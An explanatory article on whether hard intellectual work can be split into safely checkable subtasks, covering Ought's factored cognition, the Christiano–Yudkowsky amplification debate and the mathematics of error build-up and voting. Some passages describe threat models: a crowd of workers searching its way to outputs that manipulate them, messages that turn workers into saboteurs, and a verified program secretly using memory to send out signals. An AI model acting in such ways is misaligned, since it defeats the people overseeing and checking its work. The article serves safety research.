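# Can hard intellectual problems be split into subtasks that are each safe?

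## What it means to split a hard problem into safe pieces

Decomposition means splitting a problem into subtasks and combining their answers into an answer to the whole problem. Most large human projects, such as designing a car, work this way. Some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems could do very hard intellectual work in small pieces, each short enough for a person or another system to check, and that the pieces would add up to something none of the systems could have produced alone. Researchers agree that this works for some tasks but disagree about whether it extends to transformative work, meaning intellectual work important enough to change the course of events, such as a major scientific or technical breakthrough.

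The answer matters because the obvious alternative is an AI that carries out a research project from start to finish. Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a late 2022 exchange in which Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that training an AI to do consequential research would be dangerous by default. On this view, a good researcher has to keep asking what the project is for, abandon approaches that fail and find other ways to the same end. An AI that has learned to do this well may treat its own instructions the same way and look for loopholes in them. Soares later generalized the argument in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it whatever gets in the way, and he expects any AI that succeeds at long and difficult tasks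 to want things in that sense.

If workers can do transformative work in pieces of a few minutes each, perhaps no AI system needs to pursue anything for longer than that. Paul Christiano, who proposed many of the methods this section describes, was hopeful in his reply to Soares because a system can be good at answering "which action would best achieve X?" without wanting X. It may answer the same question about Y just as readily, in which case whoever writes the questions controls the goal.

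### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

The standard introduction to the subject is a thought experiment from *Factored Cognition* by Ought, a non-profit research organisation that studied this question with Christiano's help. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations. You could not describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry unless you already knew the physics. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can hand tasks to 100 assistants. They are copies of you, as able and willing as you are, and each also has 15 minutes, but they run so fast that you see their answers at once. Suppose also that each assistant has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down.

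Each level adds 100 times as much work as the one above it. The first 100 assistants supply 25 hours. The third level has 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 workers, and at 15 minutes each they supply 250,000 hours, which is about 125 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A fourth level would add 12,500 years. Yet nobody thinks about anything for more than 15 minutes, and people pass on only what they write down.

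A worker is the person or AI system that does one subtask, with limited time and information. The planner chooses how to split the problem and combines the results. Context is whatever a worker is told about the rest of the problem. In the thought experiment, everyone above the bottom layer is both a worker and a planner for the hundred people below them. The bottom layer, which holds about 99% of the people in the tree, only does subtasks. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for the general approach of solving hard problems by combining many small, mostly independent contributions from workers who do not see the whole problem. Amplification is the step that builds the tree, in which a person or model becomes more capable by delegating subtasks to copies or assistants.

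Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* turns the thought experiment into a question about algorithms. A worker, H, receives a string of text, has 15 minutes, and types a string back. H remembers nothing from one call to the next. An algorithm *f* takes a task *x* and a number *n*, makes up to *n* calls to H, and returns a solution. Ought assumes that every worker sincerely wants to help and that all have the same background knowledge. These large assumptions deliberately set aside incentives and differences in skill, which cause much of the trouble in real organisations. The remaining question is whether any *f* can combine the calls to do something H could never do alone.

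The boldest answer is the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. It holds that any cognitive task can be split into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, until every piece is self-contained and a worker can finish it in about ten minutes. The exact time limit doesn't matter to the argument. The demanding requirement is that each piece be self-contained, which means a worker can do it while knowing nothing about the larger task, whereas colleagues on an ordinary project nearly always know what the project is. For example, a worker on one piece of a hard physics problem need not have seen the problem or even know that it involves physics.

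Ought, which later ran experiments with people on such questions, thought it reasonable to expect the strongest version to be false. If it were true, H and *f* together could match any institution or tool that humanity might ever develop, and a crowd in which nobody studied could achieve whatever a person achieves by studying for years. Ought still aimed for the strongest version because it thought doing so might lead to methods that make a lot of progress before they hit a limit.

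### Four claims that are easy to run together

The hope of doing dangerous work safely in pieces needs more than the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. It needs all of the following:

- The work can be split.
- Each piece can be checked.
- Safe pieces make a safe whole.
- The cost is bearable.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, a buyer who wants to make a poison might order each ingredient from a different supplier. This splits the work at modest cost, and each supplier can check that its own product is pure and legal, but the buyer can still combine the products into a poison.

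The case for checking starts from Ought's 2022 primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, which contrasts training a system on final results alone with building it out of steps that people understand and can supervise. The primer calls factored cognition a prerequisite for supervising the reasoning of large language models more easily. It may not be enough, though, because a small step can still be hard to judge. One sample subtask in *Scalable mechanisms* is to decide whether two sentences imply a third, which a second reader could usually settle. Another is to give a quick impression of how similar two ideas are, and it is less clear what checking that answer would involve.

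Debate is one proposal for getting more out of limited checking. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Each side has a reason to direct the judge to the other's worst step. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) compares debate with amplification, in which an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. In debate, the answers come from a debater with a position to defend on the main question. The biggest threat to debate is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion whose few errors neither side can locate.

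Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes how a whole computation might fail even though each worker does what seems best in the context given. No single action looks like a mistake, and only somebody with a view of the whole could have noticed the reason for the failure. A separate worry is that the whole might pursue goals that its parts don't have. A commenter on Soares's post illustrated this with a calculator, which by itself is a tool with no stake in anything outside its sums. A larger system that uses those sums to pursue some end in the world is not a tool, even though the calculator inside it is unchanged. This limits what Christiano's reply to Soares can establish, because a model that only answers questions may have no goals, while a program that keeps asking it "what should we do next?" behaves as if it had them.

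Christiano and colleagues concede that dividing an interesting problem and solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They argue that this hardly matters for their purpose, which is to train a model in rounds. In each round, a person splits a question, copies of the current model answer the parts, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to produce the combined answer directly. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from, and the next round starts from a better model. The model learns to approximate the answers that a tree of a million workers would give, so nobody has to run the full tree.

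The model learns to reproduce the answer, which makes its work harder to check. The paper says that training discards the decomposition, and that the finished model may solve the task in a totally different way, treating the problem as a whole. The method is therefore practical only because the finished system lacks the separate pieces that people could have inspected. People can still check the pieces that went into the training data, which gives some assurance, but less than checking the work itself.

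### What makes a piece safe

"Safe" is ambiguous too. It may mean that the worker is too weak to do harm, that the worker knows too little to do harm, or that someone checks the output before it is used. In practice, a subtask can be safe in one of these senses but not in the others, and each kind of safety fails under different conditions.

The simplest protection is to use weak workers. A small language model, or a person with 15 minutes and no special training, can do only so much damage. But the training scheme of Christiano and colleagues is meant to make workers more capable. Each round produces a model that imitates the previous one working with helpers, so the workers in the tenth round are far more capable than those in the first. Anyone who relies on weak workers therefore has to stop the process while they are still weak, and hope that transformative work is possible by then.

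A worker can stay ignorant as it becomes more capable, at least for a while. Ought describes a way to arrange this using pointers, which are labels that stand in for pieces of data. A worker might receive the question "What is #1 × #2?" and pass the labels on to others without looking at the numbers. Even a malicious worker in that position can't tell whether a wrong answer would spoil a homework exercise or a bridge. The same ignorance stops an honest worker from noticing that the bridge is badly designed. Ought's remedy for unnoticed failures is a command that lets a worker inspect the entire tree of questions and answers, but a worker who can use it is no longer ignorant. A very capable worker may also be able to guess a lot from the wording of a question.

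If safety comes from checking, the worker can be both strong and well informed, but safety then depends on the checker. This sense of "safe" probably matters most for transformative work, where weak or uninformed workers may be unable to contribute. Checking protects against faults that the checker can recognise in the time allowed, but not against faults in how the planner combined the pieces, unless somebody checks that too.

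The planner doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. It has to be good at splitting research problems, know what the research is for, and decide what to do when an approach fails. Christiano and colleagues start with a human planner, but they expect that a sophisticated enough model might take over even the choice of subquestions. A model planner could then pursue a goal over a long period, which is what worries Soares, even if the workers are harmless.

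### Long multiplication and the missing concept

How much of this matters depends on the task. Long multiplication, which Ought uses as a worked example, is one of the most favourable cases. A worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks two others for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. They answer 1,505,700 and 250,950. The worker then asks a third to add these two numbers and one more 5019, and reports 1,761,669. None of them needs to know what the product is for. The rules of arithmetic determine in advance how to split the problem, and guarantee that correct parts give a correct total. There is also a quick check on the total. Because 351 is a multiple of 9, the digits of the answer must add up to a multiple of 9, and they add up to 36.

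Comparing two designs for a public transit system, an example from Christiano and colleagues, is a harder case. The comparison splits fairly naturally into usefulness, cost and risks. Usefulness splits into the routes and groups of passengers each design serves, its capacity and its reliability, and cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Unlike the previous example, this one has no rule for combining the answers. Somebody has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth against a higher bill, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this takes value judgments. Still, most people could write a sensible list of subquestions at the start.

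Finding the right concept for a new theory does not obviously split into subtasks. Before anyone has the concept, it is hard to say what the subquestions are, and a planner who could specify what the missing idea had to do might already have most of it. A researcher commenting on Karnofsky's post recalled spending several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution had to take a specific form, then becoming convinced that it did not. The researcher then asked what the result had been for and looked for another way to get that. The commenter adds that this step matters only when nobody has a correct roadmap in advance, unlike in long multiplication. A worker given "prove that the distribution takes this form" as a self-contained subtask could have reported failure, but would not have known what to try instead.

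The same commenter disagrees with Soares about what chiefly limits intellectual progress. By the commenter's account, Soares thinks it is noticing that a model of the world is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thinks it is finding useful and correct partial models among an enormous number of possibilities. This matters for decomposition because many people can share a search, provided that a worker with little context can recognise a good candidate on sight, whereas letting go of a wrong model seems to require someone who holds it.

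When there is no roadmap, Ought makes choosing an approach a subtask too. In one example from the taxonomy, a worker who has to estimate how many dimes would fill a bathtub first asks for a list of five approaches, then has others apply each of them. This works for bathtubs because everybody already knows roughly how to make such an estimate. For a new theory, the useful approach may not be on anybody's list. Ought also observes that workers who can ask subquestions and pass pointers can together carry out any computation, so if some procedure leads to the concept, they can run it given enough quarter-hours. Somebody still has to find the procedure, and Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, later argued about whether a crowd could find it without any member understanding the result.

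## The dispute over whether small workers can reach an insight none of them understands

Yudkowsky set out his side of the argument in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (March 2018), and Christiano added replies between the paragraphs. The document starts from a premise Yudkowsky expected both of them to accept, that a system of well-meaning parts can still do harm. Inferring that a system is safe because its parts are safe therefore requires a further assumption.

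He explained this with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside can hold a conversation with the room in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that following rules is not the same as understanding. Yudkowsky concluded instead that the room as a whole may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, in which case the man has no control over the conversation. If somebody outside asks what the room would like to eat, the man's own taste in food doesn't affect the reply.

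Yudkowsky thought Christiano's workers would be in the same position. When he once pressed Christiano on what a very large tree of workers would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers without any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Good intentions can guide only what a worker understands, so they can't guide a plan that no worker understands.

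### A day is long enough for algebra

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that such a system could not do, and Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization. This method trains a neural network using the slope of the error, as ordinary training does, and also its curvature, which is how the slope changes as the network's internal numbers change. For a network with a million such numbers, the full table of curvatures (the Hessian) would have a trillion entries, so the method never writes it out and only calculates its effect on one direction at a time.

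The workers in Yudkowsky's challenge are bright but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic. Each works for one day in total and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, unless they were carrying out by hand the steps of an AI program they did not understand.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because he knew of no everyday equivalent that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. By contrast, you can explain a second derivative to such a person by talking about acceleration. Even if Hessian-free optimization had an everyday equivalent, he thought, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He admitted that the method had already gone out of use by 2018, but this doesn't affect the argument.

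An obvious remedy is to give each worker more time. Yudkowsky was fairly happy with that, and believed a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things. But Christiano wanted to train models on examples of people doing subtasks, and if every subtask took a month, there would be too few examples. Yudkowsky also understood that the first models might be less able than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

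On safety, Christiano replied that he was not claiming that a system made of good neurons must be good. He thought that when a system becomes harmful, it is because specific pressures in it optimize for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. If this works, the whole plan can be safe without every worker understanding it, as long as no step introduces a search for something people don't want.

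Yudkowsky gave the example of a large enough crowd of workers, which might in effect run such a search through trial and selection, keeping whatever output the workers approve of most. If that process became much cleverer than the workers, he expected it to find outputs that manipulate them. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could jointly carry out a harmful search, and that amplification only works if they can become more capable without doing so. He thought their remaining disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be split into smaller tasks.

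They also disagreed about how far amplification could go. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves, trains a network to imitate the conclusions, and then looks ahead again with the better network. Yudkowsky replied that this works because the rules of Go determine who won. He asked readers to imagine a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, but with no rules to determine who won. You could train a second network to produce immediately what the first produces after 100 steps, and keep repeating this. But if the first network would eventually stop improving, so would its successors.

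Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they want. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people, even those with only a short time, to eventually converge on good enough answers. One person with unlimited time could learn calculus. But Yudkowsky's workers each have at most a day, so Christiano's answer holds only if a relay of them can do roughly as well as one person who keeps going, which Yudkowsky doubted.

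Christiano suggested running the experiment. The machine learning of 2018 could not invent new algorithms, so he wanted to find simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differed and test those. In the comments, he said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like this one into tiny pieces without becoming mere components, and he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one to two years. Demonstrations on the hardest tasks would be partial. Ordinary people would stand in for some parts of the reasoning, and the organisers would work out a part in detail only when somebody challenged it.

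Two years later a commenter asked whether the demonstrations had happened, and thought they had not. Christiano said that work on easier questions was making reasonable progress, but admitted that it was much slower than he had hoped. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. That may well be the right lesson, since experiments with people could be hard enough to organize to explain a two-year delay, but you would also expect the delay if Yudkowsky was right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the exchange for his newsletter, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, but he too was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

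### Human transistors

Christiano must be right in one sense, because enough workers can together carry out any computation, as Ought observed. They could even act as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a short table of rules. If a program could invent Hessian-free optimization, a large enough crowd could run it by hand, with each person looking up one rule and writing one symbol. Each subtask would take a few seconds and be simple enough for a child to check.

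Neither side wants people to serve only as machine parts that write symbols by rule, because that removes the reason for using people. Even if they were all good and moral, it would make no difference to what the machine did. Yudkowsky added that letting them write a different symbol when their conscience objected would not help, because they don't understand Hessian-free optimization and so can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

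This leaves Christiano with a dilemma. If the pieces are very small, the system can compute anything, but the workers' understanding and good intentions do not influence the result. If the pieces are large enough for the workers to understand what they are doing, their judgment does influence the result, but it is unclear how the system could reach an idea that takes more understanding than any one of them can acquire.

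Alex Zhu, commenting on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, called workers in the first situation "human transistors" and tried to say where that situation begins. Christiano had asked him whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could really fail to match one scientist working for a year. Zhu said he would be surprised if they did. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about ten thousand times as much time in total, could match one scientist with a week unless they became human transistors.

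Zhu's reason was that a new scientist must first learn what the others have found, which he guessed might take a day or two. If it takes a day and a half, 100,000 scientists with a week each have 550,000 days in total left for new work, while scientists with ten minutes each have none, however many of them there are. Zhu was not confident about where the threshold lies, and said he might revise his view of ten minutes in particular.

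Christiano answered that nobody needs to catch up on everything, because a group can divide the knowledge as well as the work. One worker might be responsible for a condition A that the true theory must satisfy, and another for a condition B. A third can then work with "the theory that satisfies A and B" without holding either condition in mind. He claimed that workers can distribute anything that people can write down formally, including calculus. He saw intuition as mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also reach by following the formal rules. A crowd that knows only algebra could presumably apply the rules for derivatives without an intuitive sense of what a derivative is.

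This seems right as far as it goes, but it comes close to the transistor comparison again. Christiano himself pointed out that if everyone is just manipulating formulas, it is hard to tell whether a theory only makes predictions or is itself a program that searches for ways to subvert the system. Another commenter thought that hard scientific problems might involve too much knowledge to pass on. A scientist could spend the whole week digesting earlier work and then vanish, leaving the next one to do the same. Christiano asked for examples of knowledge that a group of short-lived people could not hold between them.

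Christiano also had a fallback for creative insight. If workers cannot split an insight into steps, they can use a brute-force search instead, generating an enormous number of candidate ideas and testing each one. Such a search may turn up an idea that passes the test without solving the problem, but the workers can guard against this by putting far more effort into the test than into the search. They then only have to decompose the evaluation of ideas, which he thought was easier than coming up with them.

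This claims much less than the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, which is probably sensible. It requires only that workers can divide up the task of checking an insight, not the task of reaching it. The whole search would take an enormous amount of work, as a critic in the same thread pointed out, but nobody would have to run it, just as nobody would have to run the full tree of workers.

Another possible solution is for someone other than the workers to understand the program. In a separate discussion, Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky's institute faced a similar problem. Its researchers hoped to design a safe AI from first principles, which would also require breaking thinking into explicit steps that transistors can perform, such as a single logical deduction. If they succeeded, a crowd could execute the steps without understanding them, and the designers would know why the result was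 safe. A critic replied that such a design might assume an explicit goal to maximize, and that short-lived people who can't state their own values in that form would not know what to do with it.

### What a worker sees

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, noticed that readers could interpret Christiano's description of a worker in two quite different ways. A "high-bandwidth" worker has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as time allows, and applies ordinary common sense. A "low-bandwidth" worker can read only messages from a fixed, finite list and passes on everything else unread.

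Christiano speculated that a list of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that a list of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders calculated that these sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, so a low-bandwidth worker sees roughly a sentence at a time.

The restriction is there for security. A misleading philosophical argument, a piece of blackmail or some other message might turn a helpful worker into a saboteur, who could then send the same message to others. The more a worker can read, the more room there is for such an attack, and in a tree of millions of workers it only has to succeed once. If the list of possible messages is short enough, people can decide on the right response to each in advance. At one message a minute and 2,000 hours a year, 10⁸ messages would take one person about 830 years, which is feasible for a large organisation, but 10³⁰ would be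 too many for any organisation.

Once the list is complete, though, the worker is a lookup table. Saunders concluded that if you don't think a vast arrangement of lookup tables could do some task, you shouldn't think low-bandwidth workers could do it either. This amounts to accepting that the workers are like transistors and that all the human understanding goes in beforehand, when people write the table.

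Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out that people know a great deal that they can only use when they see the whole task, so splitting it up loses that knowledge. A translator who sees a few words at a time will translate worse than one who reads the page, and can't write down the missing skill as a set of rules. Christiano agreed that the workers would do some tasks less well, and suggested that they learn to safely use outside help, such as human translators.

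Saunders thought the project no longer fitted its usual description, in which an AI learns to reason from humans. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, even about hard philosophical questions such as how to make good decisions, and the AI would learn from that. With high-bandwidth workers, you can hope that a sensible person will make a decent decision without a theory of decisions, but these are the workers an attack can corrupt.

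Christiano's reason for optimism about narrow workers was a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two players try to convince a judge of what is in a picture the judge can't see. One player might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If they keep disagreeing, they eventually reach a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that workers who each see almost nothing could therefore recognise the picture by following the same claims in reverse.

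Three informal rounds are not much evidence. The honest player has also seen the picture and knows it shows a cat, so they know to talk about ears. Workers who start from the pixels lack this advantage and have to find out which of countless possible claims are worth considering.

### Choosing the next question

This difficulty arises for high-bandwidth workers too. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argued that choosing the subproblems may be most of the work of solving a problem. He thought that nearly all sustained thinking produces subproblems. If you multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you probably think first of an easier exercise, 10 × 17. Somebody who can't think of a Christmas present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. But Harth thought that the subproblems simply come to mind. We can't inspect the process that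 suggests them, any more than we can inspect how we recognise a face.

A tree of workers and a single thinker both break problems into parts. Harth compared a person who has one hour and a tree of helpers with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. The lone thinker can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, using each answer to improve the next question. The person with an hour gets much better answers but can ask only a limited number of questions.

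He showed why this matters with a simple model in which each answer increases your understanding by a fixed fraction *c* of what you already understand. After *t* questions, your understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)*ᵗ*. As an illustration, if *c* is 10% with helpers and you can ask 60 questions in your hour, you finish with about 300 times the understanding you started with. Someone thinking alone might get only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.01%, and would need about 57,000 questions to catch up. At five seconds per question, this takes about 80 hours, which leaves the lone thinker nearly a hundred years for their understanding to keep growing.

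The model is crude, as Harth acknowledged, and its result depends mostly on the assumption about *c*. He considered assuming instead that each answer takes you a fixed fraction of the way to the solution, however hard the problem is, but rejected this because the answer to a beginner's question about an unsolved conjecture in number theory brings you almost no closer to solving it. A more serious weakness is that the comparison makes each worker start from scratch. If you could write down everything you had understood by the end of the hour, the next worker could continue from there and the growth would carry on across the relay.

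Harth doubted that small workers could reach an insight none of them understands. Everything one worker passes to another has to be written down and then understood from the text, and some skills take more examples to learn than a worker can study in an hour. Reports also leave things out. Helpers working on one question may discover another that matters more to the whole project, but they send back only the answer to the question they were given.

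Harth saw no reason to expect the helpers to know the best way to think about the problem, which they would need to know to take over the planning as well. If good questions come from partial understanding, then finding the best ones in advance should be about as hard as solving the problem. Later on, the planner would have to ask again in light of everything learned so far, and would first have to explain all of it to the helpers. In his own series, for example, Harth began with essays on two subproblems and only found out by writing them that they were the wrong ones. When he was stuck, he usually needed another angle on the problem rather than help with a particular subproblem.

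Christiano had already given a partial answer to this kind of worry. He said that if a skill exists only in the trained intuition of a human brain, a tree of workers cannot copy it and has to rebuild the ability from scratch. He cares whether the workers would get there in the limit, and would accept a slow, explicit search for good questions. Harth set brute force aside when he concluded that a tree of workers would not be superintelligent, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. But Christiano's answer depends on workers recognising a good question when the search produces one, and by Harth's account that takes much of the understanding they lack.

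Harth was 85% confident that Ought would not manage to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who were unfamiliar with the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%.

Harth was more hopeful about debate, because a debater who already knows the answer can choose the split with hindsight. For example, he divided his own solution to a linear algebra textbook exercise into seven claims, only one of which a judge would have to verify. One claim was that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anyone can check with school algebra without knowing what the theorem is about. The list was easy to write only because he already had the proof. Harth thought it about 80% likely that debate would not fail for fundamental reasons, although he was disheartened by the practical problem of obfuscated arguments.

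### Theorems and short attention spans

Proofs came up again on 5 September 2021, when Yudkowsky discussed the difficulty of AI safety with Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, in an online chat that Soares moderated. They spent much of it on whether an AI could be excellent at intellectual work without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo suggested training an AI only to prove theorems. He thought it could far surpass humans at this without caring about anything outside mathematics.

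Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating what mathematics has in common with other kinds of thinking, since human mathematicians constantly pursue goals when they prove one result to get to another. But he conceded that there would be a plausible though not certain way to succeed if the world could be saved immediately by a machine-readable proof of a single theorem only mildly beyond human reach. His example was the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers and their sums. Developers could try to build a "shallow mind" that combined a very deep search with huge numbers of fairly simple patterns memorized from practice on proofs. It would not need to understand mathematics as abstractly as people do.

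In formal mathematics, a search can reach a result that no part of the system understands. This doesn't matter, because a simple program can verify every line of the proof. In the 2018 dispute, Yudkowsky had said that the workers' understanding could not keep the system from going wrong, but this verification can. He had made a similar point about AlphaGo, where the score at the end of the game corrects the system.

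Yudkowsky did not think the concession extended to science. Ngo guessed that this was partly because people have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed and added two more reasons. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model the world. On many views of science, it also has to devise experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences. He allowed that an AI which only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be an intermediate case, perhaps less dangerous than one doing active science.

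Hessian-free optimization is also somewhere in between. You can test a new training method by running it and seeing whether the network learns faster, without understanding why it works. But this test shows only that the method does what you wanted, not that it does nothing else. In 2018 Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to confirm that the program solves the cube, but much harder to confirm that it isn't also using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano proposed at the time that a smarter overseer, with some insight into the program's author, look for such side effects. He called this a hard problem.

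Ngo also imagined an AI with a short attention span, the closest parallel in the conversation to Christiano's one-day workers. Developers would train it on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at understanding the data, but if it ran for a week or a month it would lose coherence and forget what it was doing, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory.

Yudkowsky said that one obvious precaution was to limit the system's attention span, starting low and raising the limit slowly, and only as far as the problem required. He did not think that this and similar precautions would together make the problem safe. Information about the past can leak into whatever the system can still access, so it may retain more than the limit suggests. An ability can also extend beyond the range it was trained on. Yudkowsky gave the example of Transformer-XL, a language model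 that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) but turned out to work on about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said that after seeing it he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one.

Yudkowsky's larger objection was that nobody had said what to do with an AI weakened in this way. He remarked that he could build a very safe rock if a rock could save the world. Ngo suggested using the AI for safety research but conceded that he had not been very specific. Yudkowsky thought such research had very little in common with producing a machine-checkable proof.

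## What theory says about errors, memory and order when work is split

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from intuition about what a crowd of short-lived workers could do. Mathematics can settle some parts of that question, such as how fast errors build up along a chain of steps and how far a relay of workers can get when each has to read the others' notes. It is much less useful for explaining where the steps come from.

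### A thousand steps that are each 99% reliable

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, a worker gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or one success in 23,000 attempts. For an even chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly, *p* would need to be about 0.9993.

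Voting can achieve this with relatively little extra work. If three workers do each step and the majority answer is accepted, that answer is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The whole job then succeeds about 74% of the time, for three times the work. Five workers per step raise this to 99%, and seven would give a million-step job a 71% chance of success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an experiment that relied on this kind of voting.

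Voting works best when the pieces are small. If you ran the whole thousand-step job three times and voted on the final answers, all three would almost certainly be wrong. So the build-up of errors can be a reason to split the work more finely, even though it looks like an objection to splitting it.

The arithmetic depends on workers making different mistakes, though. Suppose each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading every worker to the same mistake. Voting can't correct such a mistake, so the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right can't exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many workers vote. Here only a tenth of each worker's mistakes are shared. If half were, the limit would be below 1%.

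*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI systems in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At *ρ* = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3, because adding voters averages out their chance differences but not a bias they share. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses this through the variance of the average vote, which falls to zero as *N* grows if the voters are independent but never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ* if they are correlated.

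Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

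A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the gap presumably comes from weak models outvoting strong ones, which would sometimes happen even without shared mistakes.

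*Model Capability Dominates* found that assigning voters different strategies to make them think differently, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not help. Choosing voters from different companies may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when language models judge the output of other models, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. This is a problem for any plan in which AI systems check one another's subtasks.

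There is some evidence that *pⁿ* roughly describes how often AI agents working alone succeed at long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, an agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts, perhaps because they repair their mistakes, though a mixture of more and less skilled people would produce the same pattern.

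Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same rates. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that in METR's data the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. An agent that fails a task therefore tends to fail it on other attempts, which also limits what voting can do.

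### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained the value of intermediate results with a parable about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers' phone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

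Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. By Simon's figures, Tempus completes 44 of every million watches he starts, which is the 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of the previous example. Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies. He has to make 111 of them per watch, but he loses about five parts to each call, whereas Tempus loses about 100. Simon multiplied the ratios of these figures and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. His calculation undercounts the work in the subassemblies Hora finishes. If you count every part that either man picks up, Tempus needs about 2.3 million per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000.

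Hora knows when the phone has rung, but workers usually don't know when they have made a mistake. A subtask is therefore like one of Hora's subassemblies only if somebody can check it before the next worker builds on it.

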